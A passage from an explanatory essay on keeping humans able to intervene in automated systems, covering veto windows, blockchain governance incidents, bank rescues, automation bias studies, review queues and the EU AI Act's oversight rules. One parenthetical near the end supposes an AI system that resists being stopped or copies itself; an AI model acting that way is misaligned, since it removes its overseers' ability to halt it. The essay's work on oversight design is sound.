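If *N* + *A* is greater than *H* − *E*, no window length works, because any window long enough for someone to object makes the response too late.

Suppose the water company announces, when the valves close, that it will flush the pipes. The engineer needs 4 minutes to wake up and log in, and 26 to phone around and decide. Flushing takes 40 minutes, and the care home's water tank lasts two hours. The wait before flushing must therefore be longer than 30 minutes, so that she has time to decide, and shorter than 80, so that flushing ends before the tank is empty. The 30 minutes the council allowed is slightly too short, because flushing would begin just as she decided, so an hour would be better.

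No such window exists for closing the valves when the hospital is 20 minutes away, because the window would have to be both longer than 30 minutes and shorter than 20.

The company should set the window by its slow response times rather than its average, provided the upper limit allows it. If the engineer usually needs 30 minutes but takes 70 on one night in ten, a one-hour window gives no protection on that night.

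### One window that exists and one that doesn't

Organisations that run on a blockchain provide a direct test of these conditions. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, and it can hold programs that carry out decisions automatically. In many of these organisations, people who own a tradable token vote on changes to the programs. The waiting periods are public and the software enforces them. Voting power depends on wealth, so these cases are better evidence about timing than about democratic consent.

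Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Its token holders elect a twelve-person Security Council, and any nine members acting together can change the core software immediately. In May 2026 the council learned of a flaw that would have let anyone send a message to stop the network from carrying out the token holders' most important decisions.

Such a message has to wait seven days before it takes effect. According to the council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), members learned of the flaw at 00:24 on 22 May and blocked the message at 18:50 on 24 May, about 66 hours later. If an attacker had sent the message just as members learned of the flaw, the council would still have blocked it with more than 100 hours left.

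No attack had begun, so the council did not have to detect one first. It could also have repaired the damage afterwards. The seven-day wait also rarely does irreversible harm to ordinary business, because the council can bypass it for urgent changes.

A theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, left far less time to respond. Thieves took about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, most of it in around 20 minutes, according to Geo News' *Crypto faces billion-dollar reckoning as Binance mega-hack exposes security gaps* (2026). A year earlier, Arbitrum's council needed 2 hours and 7 minutes to fix an urgent software fault, according to its notice *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). A response at that speed would have come well over an hour after most of Binance's money was gone, so any halt that could have stopped the thieves had to start without waiting for a veto.

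Designers can sometimes give people the time they lack by slowing down whatever does the harm. If an exchange holds unusually large withdrawals for three hours, its staff have three hours to stop a theft. This works only if the thieves can't switch off the hold, and those who robbed Binance may have had access to the systems that process withdrawals.

Binance otherwise had to rely on reversal, which was incomplete. Tether and Circle, which issue digital dollars, froze nearly $2.4 billion linked to the theft, a little under 38% of the total.

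Some attacks are even faster. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a security company's record of attackers moving through a network in 27 seconds, and concludes that a process in which someone reads an alert, evaluates it and withdraws access is too slow to intervene. That is true if the person has to approve or veto the response. But once software has cut off the first machine, a person can still reconnect it or extend the block to others. The figure is second-hand and does not show how fast attackers usually move.

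### Compound: the safeguard that delayed the repair

Compound is a lending service on Ethereum that rewards its users with a token called COMP. A change known as Proposal 62 took effect on 29 September 2021. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported that within hours of the change, some users could claim unusual amounts of COMP. A bug in the new code had inflated their rewards.

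Any repair had to go through the same procedure as any other change. According to Tally, a newsletter about this kind of governance, review, voting and a compulsory wait after the vote took seven days in total. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the procedure was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code, and to move the company that built Compound out of its role as primary decision-maker.

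The first repair, Proposal 63, would have temporarily switched off reward claims. Some voters opposed it because it would have disrupted other services that collected the rewards automatically. According to Compound's newsletter, it was cancelled on 6 October, and Proposal 64 fixed the bug on 8 October without that side effect. Fixing the bug took nine days, although the final vote was 1,037,107 to 0.

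About 480,000 COMP were at risk over that period, partly because a reserve kept refilling the account that paid the rewards. Shortly before the repair, Tally counted 163,000 returned and 126,000 still unclaimed. The remaining 190,000 or so, worth about $60 million, were lost, though some of that would have been lost in the first hours under any rules.

In the condition above, *W* was at least seven days and *H* was close to zero. Seven days was ample for Arbitrum's council but much too long for Compound. Proposal 62 had gone through the same procedure, including the delay, and the several members who checked it still missed the original mistake.

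Compound had a guardian who could suspend new deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations without a vote, but could not restart them. This division of power was sensible, but the guardian could not stop reward payments. To find such gaps, a designer can list everything the system can do and name the person who can stop each action.

Defenders of the delay argue that it lets users withdraw their money before a change they dislike takes effect. This is a good reason to delay new rules, but a much weaker reason to delay stopping payments that everyone agrees are wrong. Tally suggested several remedies, including a special type of vote with a shorter wait and a higher approval threshold.

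### Beanstalk: the emergency route that could do anything

Beanstalk, another organisation on Ethereum, already had an emergency route like that. A proposal with two-thirds of the votes could take effect after one day instead of about a week.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to Beanstalk that would transfer the organisation's funds. The next day the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through *flash loans*, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. In that transaction the attacker also deposited the money, gained more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept less than half of that.

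Somebody met Beanstalk's two-thirds threshold, which was meant to ensure broad agreement, by borrowing enough money. Compound counted the votes people had held at an earlier moment, so borrowing tokens just for the vote would have gained nothing there. Beanstalk also put its one-day wait before the decisive vote. A second wait after the vote might have given members time to notice the result and withdraw their funds or cancel the transfer.

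The emergency route was faster than an ordinary vote and just as powerful. Compound's guardian was also faster than a vote but could only suspend a few functions, so an attacker who took over that role could have caused disruption but not taken the money. Emergency decisions should be more limited in what they can change when there is less time to scrutinize them.

### Elected security councils and the Arbitrum freeze

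An elected council is a compromise between the two. Its members are few enough to act quickly, and voters can replace them. But Arbitrum's council has very broad powers, and its members have caused controversy by using them.

Over a weekend in April 2026, attackers, reportedly from North Korea, stole about $292 million from a service called KelpDAO. They moved some of it onto Arbitrum, where the Security Council froze 30,766 ether at 11:26 pm New York time. The frozen ether was worth about $71 million, roughly a quarter of the stolen money. The council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dates the freeze to 21 April, but it must have been Monday the 20th, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 am on the 21st.

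To do this, the council briefly changed a core program so that it could send a transaction as if it were the thief. It moved the ether to an address from which only a vote of the token holders could release it, then restored the program. This let nine people hold the money while leaving the much larger group of token holders to decide who should get it.

That decision was slow. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), a proposal to give the money to the theft's victims, estimated that the process would take 49 days: two weeks for discussion and a preliminary vote, seventeen days for the binding vote and the wait before it, and eighteen more days of waiting. Some token holders objected that people with loans tied up in the affair might get into trouble during the wait. One suggested settling how to distribute the money during the preliminary vote instead of after it, which would save time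 without removing a safeguard.

Many people on Arbitrum's forum praised the freeze but wanted rules for the next one. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the council could use the same method to impersonate any address, and asked what would prevent it from doing so for anything other than recovering stolen money. Others asked who could request a freeze and what evidence it required. One commenter praised the council for acting within a narrow scope. The council did so in April, but with the same nine signatures it could have changed far more.

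According to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?*, opponents also feared that a council that can freeze a thief's funds could be forced by outsiders to freeze anybody's. On 1 May, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice over the frozen ether. Token holders still supported releasing it in their preliminary vote, with 90.96% in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

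The court later allowed the binding vote and a transfer to Aave, but the restriction would still apply to the money after the transfer, as the Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* update explained. The opponents were partly right because, although no court had forced the council to freeze anything new, a court could tell Arbitrum what to do with the money once the council had shown that Arbitrum could control it.

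The council used the same method on 30 October to freeze assets from the Binance theft. According to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*, the vote on returning them was due to end on 4 December, five weeks after the freeze, and a court in Abu Dhabi had issued an injunction in the meantime. An organisation that lets a small group freeze property should therefore decide beforehand how it will respond to a court order and how long a freeze can last without a vote.

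### Silicon Valley Bank: a fast decision without automation

The Arbitrum council can act quickly mainly because it has few members and they already hold the necessary powers. Public authorities can act quickly in the same way, as American regulators showed in March 2023.

On Thursday 9 March, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank on Friday. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit, and officials feared that customers of other banks would rush to withdraw their money on Monday. By Sunday evening the government had announced that it would protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which regulators closed that day.

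The law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. An exception dating from 1991 applies when doing so would seriously threaten the wider economy. Using it requires approval by two-thirds of each board, the FDIC's and the Federal Reserve's, and then a decision by the Treasury secretary in consultation with the president. Both boards voted unanimously.

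Officials still had to judge the danger, but they didn't have to settle who could decide or how many votes they needed. Requiring three institutions to agree also prevented any one of them from committing the money alone. People still disagree about whether officials were right to protect the larger deposits.

Closing the bank on Friday worked as a pause. It stopped the withdrawals, and the weekend gave the boards about two days before other banks reopened. If the run had peaked on a Tuesday, they might have had only one night. The boards did not stop Thursday's run, which moved too fast for three institutions to deliberate. A standing body is a good substitute for automation if something else can pause the crisis first.

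### What happens if nobody decides

If nobody responds, an action that needs approval does not happen, while an action subject to a veto goes ahead when the veto window closes. This is true even when both arrangements involve the same people, facts and amount of time.

Silence also provides no new evidence about the alarm, so the earlier threshold still applies. The system should act by default only if *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). Suppose there is a 70% chance that flushing is the right response to a particular contaminant. If a wrongful flush does 9 units of harm to the town downstream and waiting does 1, the threshold is 90%, and the system should not flush if nobody responds. Requiring approval would therefore be better than a one-hour veto window, even though the company could fit one into its timetable.

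A default also changes who has power when people respond but disagree. A resolution of the United Nations Security Council needs nine votes from its fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. When the council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed to an unusual procedure for bringing them back, known as *snapback*. If a country that took part in the deal reported that Iran was seriously breaking it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted.

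| | Ordinary procedure | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What needs nine votes and no veto | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
| Result if the resolution fails | No new sanctions | The old sanctions return |
| Who can get their way alone | A permanent member that opposes sanctions | A permanent member that wants sanctions |

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

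Nine members had opposed keeping the sanctions lifted. If the same nine had voted to impose new sanctions under the ordinary procedure, Russia or China could have vetoed them. The default set in 2015 therefore led to a different outcome from the same opinions. This was deliberate, because the governments that wanted snapback feared that Russia or China would protect Iran with a veto.

Countries can still dispute a result that takes effect by default. Iran, Russia and China said that the three European countries had no right to use the procedure and that the return of the sanctions was invalid. A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to start the procedure two years after leaving the deal. Most council members rejected its claim that it was still a participant, and the council did not treat the sanctions as restored. The rule specified who could start the 30 days, but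 it did not name anyone to settle a dispute about whether a country qualified.

Automated systems contain defaults like these, often without a vote on them. If the valves reopen after four hours unless the engineer extends the closure, anyone who wants them open can win by delaying her decision. If they stay closed until she acts, delay helps the other side. The council should choose between these rules itself, as the governments did in 2015. (Emergency laws that lapse without a renewal vote use the same device.)

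### Who should hold each point

Many people can have the power to pause, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken action. Any operator in the control room might be allowed to stop further automatic closures. Irreversible actions should require agreement between people with different knowledge, so flushing the pipes might need approval from both the engineer and a public health officer. All of these people need at least the legal power and the technical means to act.

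A quorum makes a group harder to misuse but slower to assemble. If *k* members of a twelve-member council must agree to an action, an attacker needs to control *k* members to force it through and 13 − *k* to block it.

| Signatures needed | Chance of reaching enough members within an hour | Members needed to force an action | Members needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 98% | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 79% | 9 | 4 |
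| 11 | 27% | 11 | 2 |

If nine signatures were required, the council would fail to collect them in time in about one emergency in five. The council could require seven signatures to freeze assets and nine to change the software permanently. Members should live in different time zones and have more than one way to communicate, because the estimate doesn't hold if they are all asleep or all depend on the same broken network.

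Where one person holds the power, deputies serve much the same purpose. If the engineer is reachable 80% of the time, adding two equally reachable deputies raises the chance of finding somebody to 99.2%, again assuming independence. The software should pass the alert to the next person after a set time. If it waits five minutes for each person, reaching the second deputy takes ten minutes, which the company has to include in the time it allows for a response. Each deputy also needs full authority in writing, so that the last one doesn't spend the remaining time looking for the engineer.

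Elections and large quorums don't prevent capture by themselves. For its most important votes, Arbitrum requires half of the tokens that holders have made available for voting, with a minimum of 150 million and a maximum of 450 million, according to 品傳媒's Taiwanese report *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported 160.6 million tokens in favour of returning Binance's assets, against a threshold of 150 million. The frozen assets included 74.56 million Arbitrum tokens. If the thieves had kept them and been able to vote with them, they could have supplied almost half of the minimum quorum.

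Legal protection can make decision-makers dependent in a subtler way if it comes from one of the parties asking for money. Aave Labs offered Arbitrum's council members unlimited cover for legal claims, and Binance later made a similar offer. Both wanted the token holders to release money. Some voters complained that Aave's offer did not cover them directly, although they too might be sued over the decision. Decision-makers need protection because fear of a lawsuit gives them a reason to do nothing, but the organisation should provide it before any emergency.

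## Checking that the people at those points can really decide

The water company's engineer may have the authority and means to stop the pipes from being flushed, and an hour to decide, yet still approve whatever the software recommends. Her review then delays the response by an hour without changing the decision. An intervention point is worth the delay only if the person there catches enough of the system's mistakes without adding too many new ones.

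### Why a reviewer may add nothing

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. An engineer with this bias might follow a faulty recommendation to flush the pipes, or ignore residents' reports of a strange smell because the sensors detect nothing.

Attention also fades when a system is nearly always right. If one alert in 200 is wrong and the engineer sees two alerts a week, she will see a wrong one about once every two years. Ghanem repeats psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that as automation gets more reliable, people take over less often, in harder situations and with less recent practice.

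Even an alert and skilled reviewer has no grounds for disagreeing if her screen shows only a recommendation and an "approve" button. An organisation may also keep a human reviewer mainly to have someone to blame.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Several of these problems occurred together during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

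The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery was missing some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to check with other units. Its crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

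On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. A later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, as a defence against heavy missile attacks would need to be. But the war involved about 41,000 flights by allied aircraft and only nine Patriot engagements with ballistic missiles. With so many allied flights, even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

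People decided to fire the shot that destroyed the Tornado, but they had little information, little time and instructions to trust the software, so their approval was a weak safeguard.

### Laws that rely on a human check

Many governments assume that a person can correct an algorithm's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. He found three approaches to human oversight and argued that none reliably protects people.

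| What the policy does | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | An agency can comply by adding a person who approves everything |
| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | People often use their discretion badly |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and the usual methods of achieving it work poorly |

Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often rejecting an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

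Green cites an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of his examples come from courts, policing and welfare, where staff usually have longer to decide than in a fast crisis. They show that having time does not guarantee good review but do not measure how people perform in an emergency.

His other objection is about accountability. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable system.

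Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should review and approve this justification before the agency uses the algorithm. Under this proposal, the water company would have to show the council before the March vote how well its engineer catches errors, and the councillors would share responsibility if they ignored a poor result.

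### How often people accept wrong advice

Experiments with recent AI systems suggest that training doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

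The researchers put errors into three of the six AI recommendations shown to half the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half the recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

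An experiment with mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
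|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They also corrected 29 of their own mistakes. Time pressure did not change how often they accepted bad advice, but it made the resulting errors larger.

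*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. With AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right; when it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

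The cadets were also more willing to change their answer when they heard that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. Their military education may explain this caution, but the researchers surveyed the public three years earlier, and people who choose West Point may differ in other ways.

The pathologists and cadets committed to an answer before seeing the advice. This may partly explain why they resisted bad advice better than the radiologists, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Green and Ghanem cite earlier evidence that forming a judgment before seeing advice reduces overreliance on it. The water company could therefore show the engineer the sensor readings and ask for her view before displaying the software's recommendation. That takes time, so it suits the flushing decision better than an urgent closure.

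The screen's design matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort. If rejecting a flush requires a written explanation while approving it takes one click, the company is encouraging approval.

Warnings may help reviewers decide where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors evaluated cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which again contained errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on three other AI models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the rating will miss errors that all the models share, and a green light could then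 make doctors less careful.

### Code review under a doubled load

These experiments gave each person a handful of cases. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a real company where the number of cases grew. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

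Output per developer had nearly doubled by the end. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have simply approved the rest. Interviews with 24 developers who do a lot of reviewing, in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), link the growing volume to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review.

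The company saw no sudden fall in quality, and the share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly. Perhaps the AI reviews caught enough errors, or the lost human comments had rarely mattered. The share of reversed changes also misses security flaws and hard-to-maintain code, which may take longer to cause trouble. He and colleagues studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, and nobody there was responding to an emergency. The closest parallel to crisis response is how easily the change could be overlooked, since anyone counting completed work would have seen a success and missed the decline in human review.

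### How a queue grows

A reviewer who refuses to rush has a different problem. Suppose she clears an average of 10 cases an hour and takes them in order of arrival. The standard single-queue model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), and that no case leaves before she has reviewed it. If *μ* is the number she can clear per hour and *λ* the number that arrive, then over the long run

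average time in the system = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours

This covers both waiting and review, and holds only when *λ* is less than *μ*. In this model, the chance that a case takes longer than *t* hours is *e*^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*), which gives the last column of the table.

| Arrivals per hour | Average time in the system | Cases that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | Under 1% |
| 7 | 20 minutes | 5% |
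| 8 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 61% |

If arrivals rise from 8 an hour to 9.5, the average time from a case's arrival to the reviewer's decision quadruples. At the higher rate, with a one-hour veto window, most actions would take effect before she finished reviewing them. To finish 95% of cases within the hour, the company can send her only about seven an hour, which leaves her idle about 30% of the time. If a manager sees that idle time as waste and fills it, too many actions will take effect before she can veto them.

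In a surge, the queue has no stable average. If 30 cases an hour arrive for three hours, she clears 30 of the 90 and has 60 left. If arrivals then return to 8 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only two cases an hour, and she needs another 30 hours to clear it.

Real crises are often worse than the model because cases arrive together. The engineer needs 4 minutes to log in and 26 to decide whether to flush one district. If contamination triggers alarms in six districts at once, she finishes the third decision after 82 minutes. In a district with a care home, flushing has to begin within 80 minutes to finish before the home's tank runs dry, so she can protect only two such districts.

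Extra reviewers help, especially if they share a queue. Two people who each clear 10 cases an hour could handle 16 arrivals an hour with an average time of about 17 minutes per case, compared with 30 minutes if each had a separate queue with eight arrivals an hour. But a crisis can multiply cases faster than a company can call in trained staff. The designer therefore has to limit how many cases reach each person, for example by combining alarms with the same likely cause. The designer also has to decide beforehand which of the remaining cases can run within an envelope and which must wait.

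For the actions that do run, checking a sample carefully may work better than glancing at everything. Suppose the system takes 400 reversible actions in a day, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to examine 80 properly. If she catches 90% of the errors in a random sample of 80, she will find 3.6 on average. She would find more by rushing through all 400 only if she caught over 18% of the errors. Ghanem predicts that sampling will do better at high volumes but has not tested this.

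### When the machine is right and the person is wrong

People also make mistakes under pressure, and sometimes they overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

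Medicine offers more systematic evidence. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 50 doctors, described in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access to an AI model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access apparently had good advice available but gained little from it.

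That result favours the machine partly because somebody had already selected and written down the facts of each test case, which is much of a doctor's job. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also mentions a later trial in which AI assistance modestly improved doctors' performance.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably exaggerates people's distrust, because the analysis seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, about 44% of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them.

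Whether a reviewer helps depends on both kinds of mistake. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrules. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*

If the system is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, she must wrongly overrule fewer than about 3.2% of its correct decisions to prevent more errors than she causes. If the system improves until it is wrong only 0.5% of the time, that limit falls to 0.3%. A reviewer who was useful last year can therefore become harmful after a software upgrade, even if her performance stays the same.

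The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a wrongful flush does nine times as much harm as wrongly cancelling a needed one, the first limit rises from 3.2% to about 28%, so the engineer can be wrong quite often and still be worth having. For an urgent closure, a wrongful veto may do more harm than a wrongful closure, because it lets contamination through.

The machine's error rate is also estimated from past cases or tests, and a crisis may differ from them. Because the Patriot's operating procedures suited heavy missile attacks, they were dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft. A person is most useful when she has information the software lacks, such as a phone call reporting a house fire. If she sees only the same sensor readings as the software, the argument for letting the machine decide is much stronger.

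### Tests to ask for

An organisation that claims its reviewers can catch errors should have evidence that they do. The most direct test is to plant known errors among ordinary cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security does this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The test should include correct recommendations too, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The water company must also make sure that approving a planted error doesn't flush the pipes.

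A few planted errors prove little, because even if the engineer catches 20 out of 20, her true miss rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The rate of planted errors also matters, since errors are easier to expect when they appear in half the cases, as in the trials with doctors, than when they appear once in 200. Ghanem suggests planting errors continually, which also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert.

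Timed drills test whether people can act before the deadline. A drill at two in the afternoon, with the engineer at her desk, is weak evidence of how quickly she would respond at three on a Sunday morning. Some drills should come without warning and involve several alarms, a missing deputy or a broken phone line. The company should compare the slowest results with its veto window.

Replaying past crises tests judgment on realistic evidence. The reviewer should see only what was available at each moment, including false leads, and should not know how the crisis ended. The exercise should include false alarms, because a reviewer who sees only real contamination will learn to approve every closure.

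Override rates are easy to collect but often misread. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each overrule 100.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| System errors caught | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overruled | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 40 | 180 | 100 |

Two reviewers can both override 10% of a system's recommendations, yet one removes most of the errors and the other nearly doubles them. An override rate of zero is a warning sign if the system is known to make mistakes. Setting a target for overrides would not solve the problem, because staff could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

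Finally, the company should prove that the stop control works by using it on the real equipment. The engineer should give the command while valves are moving, and somebody should check that they reach the safe position. A message saying "stopped" is not enough, just as a ceiling that nothing enforced was not enough at Knight Capital. (Stopping an AI system that may resist or copy itself requires further tests.)

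These tests should not become a way to punish individuals. If the engineer misses planted errors because she has twice as many cases as she can handle, the company should reduce her workload. She also needs written assurance that she won't be punished for an honest decision to stop the system. Otherwise, she may approve a doubtful action because approving it is safer for her.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

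European law will require some of this for *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, employment and essential services. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop it safely with a button or similar control, and to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

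A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

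These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July, had postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The listed uses include AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water. The Act would probably cover an AI agent that chose which valves to close, but it probably doesn't cover the company's present software, because the Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows a rule people wrote.

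Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch or how quickly she must be able to stop the system. The council can set those figures itself without waiting for 2027. It could suspend permission for automatic flushing if the engineer catches fewer than 80% of planted errors, or if a night drill takes longer than the veto window.

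## Bringing decisions back to deliberation after the emergency

On the night of the false alarm, the valves closed under the rule the council had voted for, and the fire crew lost its water. By Monday morning the taps were running again, and there was nothing left to veto or override. The council still had to explain what happened, judge whether the closure was right, compensate the people it harmed and decide whether to keep the rule.

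Governments that have used emergency powers face much the same task, and emergency laws often set deadlines for parts of it.

| Step | What it is for | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Lets the people affected object and protect themselves | Households get a message within minutes, with the reason and a number to call |
| Record | Gives reviewers something to check | The company preserves the sensor readings, software logs and phone calls |
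| Ratification or lapse | Returns the decision to the body with the authority to make it | The council votes on whether automatic closures may continue |
| Inquiry | Establishes what went wrong | An outside investigator reports within three months |
| Remedy | Compensates those who bore the cost | The owner of the burnt house can claim for the extra damage |
| Revision | Stops the same mistake from happening again | The council requires a check for fires before a closure |

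A vote cannot undo a closure that has already ended, so ratification matters only if the result affects what happens next. If the council refuses to ratify, for example, the software could lose its permission to close valves, and the engineer would go back to closing them herself until the council approves a better rule.

### How long emergency powers last

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way for a government to act at once without letting the emergency become permanent (*The Emergency Constitution*, 2004). The executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet. After that, each extension would need a larger majority than the last. The table compares his proposal with four laws.

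| | First period | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman's proposal | One week, or two if the legislature is not in session | A simple majority for two or three months, then 60%, 70% and 80% for two months at a time |
| South Africa | 21 days | A simple majority, then 60%, for up to three months at a time |
| Canada, for a public order emergency | 30 days, unless either house of parliament ends it sooner | A cabinet decision for up to 30 days at a time, which either house can overturn |
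| Pennsylvania, since 2021 | 21 days | A vote of the legislature |
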